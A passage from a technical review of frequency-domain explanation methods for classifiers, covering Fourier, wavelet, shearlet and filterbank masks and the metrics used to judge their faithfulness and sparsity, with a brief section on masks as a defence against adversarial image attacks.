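A defence has to work without the clean image. Basile and colleagues trained class-level masks on attacked images to make the network return the correct label again, and measured accuracy on clean and attacked images. They used the Fast Minimum Norm attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction.

| Images | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with class-level masks |
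|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| Attacked with Fast Minimum Norm | 0.04 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

With the masks applied, accuracy on attacked images was almost as high as on clean ones. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably come from the masks themselves, which remove frequencies needed to classify some clean images correctly. This loss is large enough that filtering every image raises overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than roughly 11% to 21% of them.

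Fast Minimum Norm is also relatively easy to undo. Because it makes the smallest change that works, the attacked image lies just across the boundary between two classes, and weakening the attack slightly can bring it back. An attack that uses its full perturbation budget, as PGD typically does, pushes the image further past the boundary, so recovery from a minimum-norm attack is not a sound estimate of recovery from a stronger one.

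Basile and colleagues caution that an attacker who knows the masks could get around them. Such an attacker can treat a mask as the first layer of the network, backpropagate through it, and put the whole attack into frequencies it lets through. The accuracies of 0.72 to 0.78 therefore apply to attackers who do not know the mask exists. A defender also does not know the class of an incoming image, so a class-level mask is useful in practice only if it works for images of other classes.

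### Newer models

Very few studies published since 2025 train a Fourier mask to explain a frozen classifier, and none seem to do so for large pretrained vision models such as DINOv3 or for medical images. Basile and colleagues used ViT-B/16, a 2020 design. Related work uses searches or fixed filters instead of trained masks.

The closest related work is *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), which searches for class-level on/off masks for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It tests convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CCT, a compact transformer that also uses convolutions. The search starts with large square patches of the spectrum. It draws many random selections of 60% of the patches, measures the model's loss for each class on images filtered with each selection, and keeps the best selections. The next stage divides these into smaller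 patches and again keeps 60%. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). This procedure fixes the mask's size in advance, with no penalty weight to tune and no shrinkage.

Random selections test frequencies in groups, which matters when some frequencies help only in combination. An earlier method removed one frequency at a time and measured the change in loss. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, both methods produced masks that kept about 5% of the frequencies. With the masks from the group search, a ResNet-18 recognised at least 60% of the test images in six classes, compared with two classes for the earlier method. It recognised 88% of airliner images with the group search's masks and 8% with the earlier method's. On the full ImageNet, the group search took 220 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the earlier method.

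For one class, "window screen", ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the original images but 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues call such a small, sufficient set of frequencies a shortcut and associate most of these shortcuts with texture. The test includes only images of window screens, so it does not show how many other images the model would label as window screens after the same filtering. For many other classes, accuracy was close to zero when only 5% of the frequencies remained. The perfect scores of Karantzas and colleagues' sparse masks therefore do not carry over to a setting where each class has a single mask and the model chooses among a thousand classes.

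Classes with shortcuts did better than the rest on images with noise, blur or weather effects, and under a simple adversarial attack, the fast gradient sign method. They did worse on ImageNet-Renditions, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys that lack the original textures. So relying on a few frequencies can help or harm a classifier, depending on whether those frequencies are still present in the new images.

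*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested recent models with a fixed filter that kept only frequencies at or above 32 cycles per image. DINOv3 kept 65% of its normal accuracy and DINOv2 kept 60%, compared with 54% for SigLIP and 49% for CLIP, both trained on captioned images. The test fitted a new final layer to 16 filtered images per class, so it measures how much high-frequency information the models' features contain. A classifier fitted to normal images might not use that information.

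The frequencies a classifier relies on depend on its task as well as the model. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) examines detectors of AI-generated images built on DINOv3 and MetaCLIP2. Its tests combine the low frequencies of a real image with the high frequencies of a regenerated version, and vice versa. The detectors' decisions depended mostly on the low frequencies, and swapping only a narrow band at the bottom of the spectrum could change a decision from fake to real. A detector built on DINOv3 can therefore rely mainly on coarse structure, even though the model's features contain plenty of fine detail.

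*Seeing Why* (2026) trains a Fourier mask together with a classifier designed for optical and quantum hardware, so the mask is part of the model rather than an explanation of an existing one. The mask can change phases as well as magnitudes.

### Medical images

Medical researchers have used both frequency analysis and optimised masks, but apparently not together. *SSplain* (2025) trains sparse, smooth masks to explain a classifier of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. Its masks apply to pixels, which makes sense because the evidence lies in the blood vessels and a doctor needs to know which ones matter.

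In tissue images, Şirin and colleagues found that even large pretrained models, including some built for pathology, can depend on a few of the lowest frequencies, which is risky when those frequencies are disturbed. In their experiments, artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, lowered the accuracy of networks trained on texture images by as much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. These gains came from retrained networks, so they do not explain the original networks' decisions.

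In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest X-rays using only the images. They averaged the magnitudes in each ring of an X-ray's spectrum and grouped X-rays whose averages changed similarly from ring to ring. They then trained classifiers for three lung conditions on one hospital's images and tested them on images from four sources. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and class balance, in some cases almost twice as much. The method can warn that a classifier is unreliable on a certain kind of X-ray, but it can't show whether the classifier fails because it uses the unusual frequencies or because those frequencies accompany some other problem, such as a different scanner. A natural next step would be to train one mask on a group where the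 classifier fails and another on a group where it is reliable.

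## Masks on wavelets, shearlets and frequency bands

A mask on Fourier coefficients selects frequencies but doesn't show where in the image they occur. Kolek and colleagues discuss a photograph that a neural network labels "sports car". It shows a sports car, an SUV and some dogs. Suppose a Fourier mask keeps a strong wave of 40 cycles across the photograph's width. The wave might come from the bars of the sports car's grille, from the SUV's grille or from the dogs' fur. The mask doesn't show which, because each Fourier wave crosses the whole image at constant strength.

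Suppose also that one row of the photograph crosses four pixels of plain road and then four pixels of the grille:

(2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 1)

Its eight coefficients have magnitudes of about 16, 1.1, 0, 2.6, 4, 2.6, 0 and 1.1. The 16 carries the mean brightness, and the 4 belongs to the fastest alternation, which matches the bars. A mask that keeps only these two coefficients produces

(2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5)

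The bars now cover the road too, at half their original contrast. In the full row, the four smaller coefficients cancel the bars on the left and strengthen them on the right. So the Fourier transform records where the grille is only in how several waves combine, and no single mask weight shows it.

### Wavelets and shearlets

A wavelet is a short wave that dies out away from its centre. The wavelet transform describes an image with copies of one basic shape, the mother wavelet, stretched to different sizes and moved to different places. Each coefficient therefore has a scale, which roughly corresponds to frequency, and a position.

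The Haar wavelet, the simplest version, replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference. In the row above, the averages of the four pairs are (2, 2, 2, 2) and the half-differences are (0, 0, 1, 1). Repeating the procedure on the averages gives differences of zero and an overall average of 2. Only three of the eight resulting numbers are nonzero: the overall average and one difference for each pair of grille pixels. Setting the last difference to zero gives (2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2), which removes one bar of the grille and leaves the road pixels unchanged.

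The reduction in coefficients is much greater for isolated details. If a row of 1,024 pixels contains a single bright pixel on a black background, all 1,024 Fourier coefficients are nonzero, but only 11 Haar coefficients are. However, wavelets are less precise in frequency, because each scale spans about a factor of two. Grilles with 40 and 60 bars across the image would mostly fall into the same scale, while a Fourier mask could separate them easily.

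For an image, the transform produces three sets of coefficients at each scale, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail, plus a thumbnail that holds the coarsest content. With Haar wavelets and five scales, a 256 × 256 image has 49,152 coefficients at the finest scale, 192 at the coarsest and 64 in the thumbnail. The total across all five scales and the thumbnail is 65,536, the same as the number of pixels.

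Wavelets are about as long as they are wide, so it takes many small ones to follow the outline of a car. Shearlets are elongated and can point in many directions. When a shearlet's width shrinks by some factor, its length shrinks only by the square root of that factor. At a width of 1/64 of the image, its length is about 1/8, so around eight shearlets can cover a straight edge across the image that would need 64 wavelets of the same width. The shearlet transform that Kolek and colleagues use is highly redundant, with 49 coefficients for every pixel in each colour channel, so the number of surviving shearlets is not comparable with the number of surviving wavelets.

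### One formula for any representation

The training objective barely changes from one representation to the next. In the general formulation by Kolek and colleagues, the image x is f(h), where h is a list of k coefficients and f is the function that rebuilds the image from them. For a mask m and random fill values v, the masked image is

y = f(m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ v)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. With Φ for the classifier and d for the measure of distortion, the ideal mask solves

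minimise E[d(Φ(x), Φ(y))] subject to m ∈ {0, 1}ᵏ and ‖m‖₀ ≤ ℓ

where E is the average over random fills and ℓ is the number of coefficients the mask may keep. This is a rate–distortion problem, a term from the theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the amount of information kept and the distortion is the damage done. Wavelet compression keeps the coefficients that best rebuild the picture, which are usually the largest ones. An explanation mask keeps the coefficients that best preserve the classifier's output. In practice, weights between 0 and 1 and an L1 penalty replace the on/off mask and the cap, as for Fourier masks.

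The formula describes a Fourier mask if f is the inverse Fourier transform, and a pixel mask if f returns the coefficients unchanged. The choice of f determines the question being asked, which Kolek and colleagues call the "interpretation query". They suggest Fourier coefficients to find the smooth part of a signal that leads to a decision, and wavelets to find the relevant piecewise smooth part, meaning smooth regions with sharp borders. "Smooth" is a little misleading for Fourier masks, since a mask that keeps one very fine ripple is as sparse as one that keeps a single gentle gradient.

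Kolek and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of representation matters with a toy classifier of points in the plane, which depends on a point's angle but not its distance from the origin. In polar coordinates, a mask can keep the angle and randomise the distance with little distortion. In x and y coordinates, randomising either one changes the angle, so a mask that keeps only x or only y does not work well. Training would still return a mask in x and y, and that mask would not reveal that a better representation existed.

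The function f can also be nonlinear. Kolek and colleagues mention earlier work that separated magnitude from phase to find out which mattered more to an audio classifier. The same could be done for images, where an ordinary Fourier mask removes magnitude and phase together.

### CartoonX

CartoonX, the wavelet method that Kolek and colleagues published in 2022, applies this formula to the wavelet coefficients. Writing W for the wavelet transform, it minimises

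E[d(Φ(x), Φ(y))] + λ‖m‖₁, with y = W⁻¹(m ⊙ Wx + (1 − m) ⊙ v)

All three colour channels share one mask. Kolek and colleagues found that filling with their scale-matched noise gave much more meaningful explanations than filling with zeros. Different mother wavelets gave consistent results, except for Haar, which produced images made of large squares.

The output is a picture instead of a heatmap. For the car photograph, it shows the sports car in detail and blurs the SUV and the dogs. Kolek and colleagues conclude that the SUV and the dogs are irrelevant to the label, but the picture supports only the narrower conclusion that the network can assign the label without their fine detail.

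The blur is ambiguous because the L1 penalty is the same for a wavelet of any size. With Haar wavelets and five scales, a coefficient covers 32 × 32 pixels at the coarsest scale and 2 × 2 at the finest, so the penalty per pixel is 256 times smaller for the coarsest content. The thumbnail and the coarsest details make up 256 coefficients, or 0.4% of the mask. The published penalties on a full mask range from 20 to 80, so keeping all 256 adds a penalty of between about 0.08 and 0.31. A blurred dog may therefore remain because its rough shape helps the network slightly, or because the dog and the car share a coarse wavelet.

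Some of the faint detail in these pictures may also come from unfinished training. The published examples used 2,000 Adam steps with a step size of 0.001, so a weight falling at full speed needs half the run to go from 1 to 0. By the earlier formula for noisy gradients, an ignored weight doesn't reach zero before the run ends if the noise in its gradient has a standard deviation above about 1.7λ. The noise could easily be that large, since λ is only 0.0003 to 0.0012 per entry.

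The network also never classifies the picture that the reader sees. During training, it receives colour images with noise in place of the removed coefficients, whereas the final picture applies the mask to a greyscale version and sets those coefficients to zero. Calling a CartoonX picture sufficient for the label therefore requires first running that picture through the classifier.

Kolek and colleagues consider the method especially useful for explaining a classifier's mistakes. One network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the man seems to be holding a baby. The network labelled another photograph, of the back of a man in a striped sweater, "screw", and the mask kept stripes that resemble a screw's thread. These readings are plausible, but they come from viewers who already knew the wrong label. Editing the photographs, for example by changing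 how the man holds the dog, would test them. Kolek and colleagues also show pictures they could not interpret, including those for a vulture and a cliff.

### WaveletX and ShearletX

In their later paper, Kolek and colleagues deal with the blur by penalising the masked image as well as the mask. WaveletX maximises

E[Φ_c(y)] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖W⁻¹(m ⊙ Wx)‖₁

where Φ_c is the probability of class c. The last term, the spatial penalty, measures the absolute pixel values that remain when the removed coefficients are zero. Setting λ₂ to zero gives CartoonX again, with the class probability as the quantity to preserve.

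The spatial penalty removes blurry areas that remain only because keeping them adds little to ‖m‖₁. A Haar coefficient of size c, taken alone, adds 32|c| to the sum of absolute pixel values at the coarsest of five scales but only 2|c| at the finest. The spatial penalty is therefore much larger for a large blur than for a small detail, although both add the same amount to ‖m‖₁. In the car photograph, the blurred SUV and dogs should turn black unless they raise the probability of "sports car".

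The penalty is biased against bright areas if pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, because a dark area then adds almost nothing to the penalty and a bright one adds a lot. All else being equal, the mask would remove more of a white car than of a black one, even if the network used both in the same way.

ShearletX uses the same objective with the shearlet transform in place of W. Kolek and colleagues chose λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10 for WaveletX, and λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2 for ShearletX, but note that many other combinations are possible. If both norms are averages, as the size of λ₁ suggests, these settings limit the brightness of the resulting image. The class probability is at most 1, and an empty mask incurs no penalty, so the penalties on the best mask add up to at most 1. The average pixel value is then at most 0.1 for WaveletX and 0.5 for ShearletX. A photograph with an average of 0.45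 would have to lose at least 78% of its brightness under WaveletX, but the ShearletX limit would not affect it.

ShearletX produces sharper outlines than WaveletX because shearlets fit edges better than wavelets do. Its mask can also drop the broad colour of a surface and keep the outline, even though all three colour channels share one mask, because that colour is stored in coarse coefficients. In the published examples, ShearletX kept the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog, which suggests that those colours mattered to the classifier.

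The advantage over pixel masks is clearest where objects overlap. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child, so the network can apparently recognise the instrument without a player. A smooth pixel mask has to keep or remove both wherever the child is behind the strings. In the car photograph, the same property could separate the car's outline from reflections in its paint.

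### Running times

All the times below are for MobileNetV3-Small, a network designed for phones. Kolek and colleagues measured CartoonX separately from the two later methods, so small differences in time between the papers mean little.

| Method | Mask entries for a 256 × 256 image | Steps | Total time | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartoonX | about 65,500 | 2,000 | 45.10 s | 0.023 s |
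| WaveletX | about 65,500 | 300 | 7.99 s | 0.027 s |
| ShearletX | about 3.2 million | 300 | 54.26 s | 0.181 s |

Each step in these runs averages over 16 noise samples. CartoonX and WaveletX take about the same time per step, and WaveletX finishes sooner only because it runs fewer steps, with a step size 100 times larger. Kolek and colleagues describe ShearletX as roughly five times slower than both WaveletX and smooth pixel masks. In their timings, ShearletX took 4.7 times as long as smooth pixel masks, which took 11.61 seconds, but 6.8 times as long as WaveletX.

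Heatmaps based on gradients are far faster. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, took 0.31 seconds. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, bring this speed to wavelets by computing the gradient of the class score with respect to each wavelet coefficient, without training a mask. In their example of an elephant, the important coefficients around the trunk and ears include fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges. But a gradient measures the effect of a small change to a coefficient, which can differ from the effect of deleting it with a mask. In the polar example by Kolek and colleagues, the classifier's local behaviour points to the wrong coordinate because the large distortions occur further away. Kasmi and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging gradients over noisy copies or along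 a path. They also evaluate the rankings with insertion and deletion scores, which track the classifier's output as the test adds or removes the highest-ranked components. But the method only ranks coefficients, whereas training a mask searches directly for a small set that preserves the prediction.

CartoonX and ShearletX also need access to the classifier's gradients, which some users lack. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) combines Haar wavelets with an L1 penalty using only the classifier's outputs. But its wavelets describe a map of importance over image regions rather than the image itself, so the result shows where the evidence is but not at what scale.

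### Masking whole bands

Giving one weight to a whole range of frequencies can also make Fourier masks easier to interpret. Brüsch and colleagues do this in FLEXtime, a method for one-dimensional signals such as speech and EEG (recordings of electrical activity in the brain). They compare it with FreqMask, a baseline they built that puts a separate weight on each Fourier coefficient.

FLEXtime begins with a filterbank, a set of filters that each let through one band of frequencies. If h_l is filter number l and ∗ means convolution, which slides the filter along the signal, the masked signal is

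X_m = Σ_l m_l · (h_l ∗ X)

The filters have finite length, so each output value is a weighted sum of a limited stretch of the signal. For recognising spoken digits, Brüsch and colleagues used 128 filters of 501 samples each. At 8,000 samples per second, each band is about 31 Hz wide and each filter lasts 63 milliseconds. Filters that short can't separate frequencies much less than 16 Hz apart, so neighbouring bands overlap. Brüsch and colleagues therefore interpret a mask by computing the combined frequency response of the weighted filters.

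Training minimises the cross-entropy for the explained class plus the thresholded L1 penalty. With 128 bands and r = 0.10, the penalty starts when the mask's weights sum to more than 12.8. FreqMask uses the same two terms plus its smoothness penalty, but for this task it trains 4,001 weights instead of 128. Brüsch and colleagues think the smaller problem is easier to optimise, which may be one reason FLEXtime was generally more faithful.

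FreqMask is harder to interpret because it replaces a removed coefficient with the average amplitude of the 21 frequencies centred on it. Where amplitudes vary slowly with frequency, this average is about the same as the coefficient's own amplitude, so removing the coefficient mainly changes its phase. A low weight in such a region therefore doesn't show that the classifier would work without energy at that frequency.

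### Content between Fourier coefficients

A more basic problem affects every mask on single Fourier coefficients. In a recording of one second, the coefficients lie at whole numbers of hertz, so a steady tone of 10.5 Hz has no coefficient of its own. About 81% of its energy goes into the coefficients at 10 and 11 Hz, and the rest spreads over all the others. If a mask keeps only those two, the result is no longer a steady tone. Its strength at time t, as a fraction of the original, is

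(4/π) · sin(πt)

The tone fades to nothing at both ends of the recording and is 27% too strong in the middle. To preserve it accurately, a mask has to keep many coefficients, which makes the classifier seem to need a wide range of frequencies. A single weight on the band from 8 to 13 Hz would capture nearly all of the tone.

A grille with 10.5 bars across the image spreads over many Fourier coefficients. Zooming out slightly, so that exactly 11 bars fit, would concentrate it in one conjugate pair. Two nearly identical photographs could therefore have masks with very different numbers of entries, even if the classifier treated them alike.

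Sharp cut-offs also introduce artifacts. Brüsch and colleagues took a recording of a man saying "one" and set every coefficient outside 124–130 Hz to zero. This added oscillations to the first 2,800 samples. A finite filter for the same band avoided them because its response falls off gradually at the band's edges.

Bands are also easier to understand when experts already have names for them. In sleep recordings, FLEXtime's average mask for the N2 stage had a peak near 13 Hz, which matches sleep spindles, bursts of brain activity at 12 to 14 Hz typical of this stage. In one recording of the spoken digit 6, the mask also kept high frequencies. When Brüsch and colleagues applied only the high-frequency part of the mask, the model still recognised the digit. This is good evidence that the high frequencies were sufficient, but a FLEXtime mask doesn't show when in the recording they occurred.

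### A version for images

For images, the bands have to divide a frequency plane instead of a line. *Beyond Compression* measures how an image's energy is distributed over rings whose boundaries grow by a constant factor, and its scheme could also serve for masks. *Beyond Compression* (2026) uses 12 rings with boundaries

r_k = exp(log r_min + (k/12)(log R_max − log r_min))

where r_min = 1 excludes the mean brightness and R_max is the highest frequency in the image. In a 256 × 256 image, each boundary is about 1.54 times the previous one. The innermost ring contains 8 coefficients and the outermost about 22,000. This spacing compensates for the weakness of high frequencies in photographs, but it also means that a plain L1 penalty charges the same for 8 coefficients as for 22,000.

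The shape of the rings also matters. Circular rings beyond 128 cycles fit only in the corners of a 256 × 256 spectrum, so they contain only diagonal waves. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) uses square rings, which keep the density of coefficients constant. But square rings mix frequencies, so a ring at 64 cycles contains horizontal waves of 64 cycles and diagonal waves of about 90.

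An image version of FLEXtime would also need filters with gradual edges, to avoid ripples around every outline in the photograph. The two members of each conjugate pair should receive the same weight, and mean brightness should have its own weight. The filters should add up to exactly 1 at every frequency, so that a full mask returns the original image. FLEXtime's filterbank doesn't guarantee this. Brüsch and colleagues say this is rarely a problem because the masks are sparse, but it means the classifier's output may change before the mask has removed anything.

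With only 12 rings, the mask does not need to be trained. There are 4,096 possible on/off masks, and with zero fill each needs one run of the classifier. Trying them all is practical, since ShearletX processes 4,800 noisy images to explain one photograph. This search finds the best mask for any chosen number of rings, without a penalty weight or stopping rule. Dividing each ring into eight directions would give 96 weights and make an exhaustive search impossible, so the L1 penalty would then be useful.

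### The same photograph in five representations

The table below compares the masks on the sports car photograph. The wavelet row includes the published CartoonX result, and the other rows are inferred from how each mask works.

| Mask on | One weight controls | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | One place | The network needs the area around the car | Whether it uses the outline, the paint or the grille |
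| Fourier coefficients | One wave across the whole image | The network needs a pattern with the spacing and direction of grille bars | Whether the bars belong to the car or the SUV |
| Frequency rings | A range of frequencies | Coarse shapes are enough, or fine detail is necessary | Where the detail is and which way it runs |
| Wavelets | One scale at one place | The car's detail matters, while the SUV and the dogs can be blurred | The exact spacing of the bars |
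| Shearlets | One scale, place and direction | The car's outline matters more than the reflections on it | The exact spacing of the bars |

The best choice of mask depends on what the user suspects the network might be relying on. A wavelet or shearlet mask can directly test whether it relies on the SUV. Ring or Fourier masks are more suitable for testing camera noise or uneven lighting, which affect the whole photograph. A wavelet mask would need thousands of separate weights to represent the same noise, and each weight would add to the L1 penalty.

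## Measuring the trade-off between sparsity, faithfulness and readability

Two masks for the same photograph can differ in how much they keep, how well they preserve the classifier's output and how easily a person can interpret them. Each property needs its own measure. Several of the usual measures were designed for pixel heatmaps and can mislead when applied to a frequency mask.

### Faithfulness of a finished mask

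The simplest measure is the retained class probability, which Kolek and colleagues use for ShearletX. With f_c for the classifier's probability for class c, it is

R = f_c(x_m) / f_c(x)

If masking lowers the probability of "bus" from 0.95 to 0.55, R is 0.58, and if it raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.95, R is 1.73. A value above 1 doesn't indicate extra faithfulness, because masking has still changed the classifier's output.

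Accuracy after masking is the share of masked images that the classifier labels correctly. It does not measure the classifier's confidence, and it counts a mask as a failure if the mask faithfully reproduces the classifier's mistake. Counting how often the label matches the classifier's original prediction avoids the latter problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists decisions that affect such scores, including whether to use the predicted or the true class, how large the removed pieces are, and what value replaces them.

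By the same study's standard, a faithful explanation identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A keep mask can retain the full probability and still fail this standard, for example by keeping only one of two buses. Testing the complementary mask as well shows how much evidence the keep mask left out. In the single-image experiment by Karantzas and colleagues, the masks had perfect accuracy, but their complements were also sufficient for about half of the images.

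### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion curves test a ranking of features instead of a single mask. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill values and adds the features in order of importance. Deletion starts from the original image and removes the most important features first. For d features, the area under the insertion curve is

AUC_ins = (1/d) Σᵢ f_c(image with only the top i features)

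For example, if restoring four features one at a time gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the area under the insertion curve is their average, about 0.84. The area under the deletion curve is the same average with the top i features removed instead. A good ranking has a large insertion area and a small deletion area, and many papers report the difference between the two.

These curves work poorly for a sparse mask because most of its weights are tied at zero. If a mask keeps 2% of the coefficients, 98% of the insertion curve depends on an order that the mask doesn't provide. Kolek and colleagues had this problem when they compared ShearletX with three gradient-based heatmaps, averaging the curves over 50 ImageNet images for each of three classifiers. ShearletX started best, with a rapid rise in probability, but the probability collapsed after the peak. They attribute the collapse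 to adding the zero-weight coefficients in arbitrary order.

The percentages on the horizontal axis were not comparable either. One per cent of the shearlet coefficients is about 32,000 numbers per colour channel, while one per cent of the pixels is about 655. Kolek and colleagues also ranked pixels by their magnitude in the ShearletX picture, which gave the best insertion curves on two of the three classifiers. To reduce ties, they lowered the sparsity penalty from 1 to 0.5 and the spatial penalty from 2 to 0.5, so the masks in this test differed from those in the first.

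A ranking can also be trained directly. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network called Ra-NEM to rank an image's pixels for a frozen classifier. At each training step they drew a random number k, kept the top k pixels and rewarded a high class probability, which on average increases the insertion area. Across four ImageNet classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 0.494 on average, compared with 0.386 for the smooth pixel masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may be biased, because smooth pixel masks don't rank every pixel. Ra-NEM is also trained on nearly the same quantity that the test measures, so its high score is unsurprising.

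The fill value also affects these scores. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros as the fill and 0.261 with blur, although it stayed ahead of two other methods with every fill tested. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the fill. Insertion rankings were more stable, but mostly because of how the classifier responds to images unlike its training data.

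Picard and colleagues prove that the best ranking can depend on the fill even for a linear model, and this also holds for waves. Suppose a score is the strength of one wave plus five times the strength of another, and the strengths are 10 and 1. Setting the first wave to zero lowers the score by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5. But if the fill changes each strength by 1, the score changes by 1 for the first wave and by 5 for the second, so the ranking reverses. Zero fill ranks waves by strength times sensitivity, as the mask gradient does, while noise of a fixed size ranks them by sensitivity alone. In photographs, the first ranking favours low frequencies much more than the second.

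According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score, even if stable, shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce confidence in the chosen class along the path tested. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that insertion and deletion don't measure whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one. For example, a mask for "foxhound" might keep frequencies that support every breed of hound, and the foxhound probability alone would not show this.

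### Size and complexity

Counting nonzero conjugate pairs is the most direct measure of a mask's size, but it needs a cut-off. Entropy avoids the cut-off by treating the weights as shares of a total:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ = mₖ / Σⱼ mⱼ

A mask with n equal weights and zeros elsewhere has H = ln n, so e^H acts as an effective number of frequencies. The mask (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) has shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and an effective number of 1.96. Shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the entropy unchanged, so it can't make a mask look sparser.

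*Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision systems for vehicles, uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. With the weights in ascending order, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (m₍ₖ₎ / ‖m‖₁) · (K − k + 0.5) / K

For an on/off mask that keeps s of K entries, this simplifies to 1 − s/K, the share of entries removed. With 32,770 independent weights, a mask that keeps 50 frequencies scores 0.9985 and one that keeps 500 scores 0.985, so the index is almost useless for comparing very sparse masks. It also rises if a larger image adds frequencies that every mask removes.

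None of these measures depends on where the surviving frequencies lie. Brüsch and colleagues therefore also measure total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights:

S = Σₖ |mₖ₊₁ − mₖ|

Ten neighbouring frequencies in the middle of the spectrum give a total variation of 2, while ten isolated ones give 20. The entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, in both cases. For an image, the sum would run over vertical as well as horizontal neighbours. A low value indicates a tidy mask, but an untidy mask can still describe one simple pattern. For example, sharp-edged stripes with 10 cycles across an image also contain waves of 30 and 50 cycles. A mask that keeps these three frequencies has three times the total variation of a mask with three neighbouring frequencies.

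### The conciseness–preciseness score

Kolek and colleagues combine faithfulness and size in a single number, the conciseness–preciseness score:

CP = retained class probability / retained image information

They measure the information left after masking as the entropy of the squared coefficients, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, or the sum of absolute pixel values. They divide each by its value for the original image.

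A ratio can reward a mask that has lost most of the prediction:

| Mask | Retained probability | Retained information | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |

Mask B scores twice as high as mask A but loses four fifths of the class probability. A safer procedure is to set a minimum retained probability, such as 0.9, and compare the sizes of the masks that reach it.

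With the entropy version, removing a dominant coefficient can also increase the "retained information". The row (3, 2, 1, 2) has coefficients (8, 2, 0, 2), whose squares are 64, 4, 0 and 4. The 64 makes up most of the total, so the effective number of coefficients is only 1.53. Deleting the 8 leaves two equal coefficients and an effective number of 2. The retained information is then 131%, although the mask has only removed the mean brightness. Fourier masks are especially prone to this problem because the mean brightness usually dominates the spectrum of a photograph.

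Kolek and colleagues computed all three scores for 500 random ImageNet images classified by ResNet-18. On average, ShearletX scored higher than WaveletX and smooth pixel masks on all three. It also scored higher than smooth pixel masks when those masks were limited to 5%, 10% or 20% of the image, and when the classifier was MobileNetV3-Small. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint had the highest entropy-based score, but Kolek and colleagues disqualified them because these masks created many false edges.

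The comparison covered a range of area limits for the smooth masks, so ShearletX is unlikely to have won only because those masks were too large. The third version of the score is less independent, because its denominator is the sum of absolute pixel values, which the spatial penalty trains ShearletX and WaveletX to reduce. The other two versions measure information in different units for each method, so a ratio of 10 for shearlets and a ratio of 10 for pixels may not represent equally simple pictures.

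### Drawing the curve

A trade-off curve shows size and faithfulness separately. Its points come from the same sweep that helps to choose the penalty weight λ. The horizontal axis shows the number of conjugate pairs, preferably on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows the retained probability, measured with the surviving weights set to 1. At each count, the curve shows the highest retained probability found among masks with no more than that many pairs. The curve can have gaps where a small change in λ removes many frequencies at once, and masks from several random starts can fill some of them.

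For a set of images, it is better to average the curves at fixed numbers of pairs, such as 50, 100 and 200, than at fixed values of λ. The same λ may leave 20 pairs in one image and 2,000 in another, so an average at that λ would not represent either image.

One point per method can't show which method is better overall. Suppose method A retains 60% of the probability with 50 frequencies, while method B retains 90% with 400. A might still be more faithful at equal size, retaining 95% with 400 frequencies. The methods' curves can also cross, in which case the better method depends on how many frequencies the reader will accept. Two points show which method is better only if one mask is both smaller and more faithful than the other, and then only at that size.

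Møller and colleagues point out that an insertion curve is a kind of trade-off curve, since it gives the class probability for every number of features. But in a ranking, each set of features must contain all the smaller sets. Suppose wave A is the best single wave, with a probability of 0.4, while waves B and C together give 0.9 and any pair that includes A gives 0.5. A ranking must start with A to reach 0.4 with one wave, but then it can reach only 0.5 with two. Separately trained masks can reach 0.4 with one wave and 0.9 with two.

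The plot should also include a random mask of the same size as a control, and a mask that keeps the strongest coefficients as a harder one. If a trained mask is barely more faithful than the second control, its faithfulness probably comes from preserving most of the image.

### Results on signals

The most detailed figures for learned frequency masks come from Brüsch and colleagues, who compared FreqMask and FLEXtime with five other methods and a random baseline. They measured faithfulness as the mean probability the classifier assigns to the true class when given only the top-ranked 10% of frequencies, and complexity as the entropy of the whole explanation.

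| Task | Faithfulness, random | Faithfulness, FreqMask | Faithfulness, FLEXtime | Complexity, FreqMask | Complexity, FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 0.606 | 0.795 | 0.968 | 1.96 | 4.72 |
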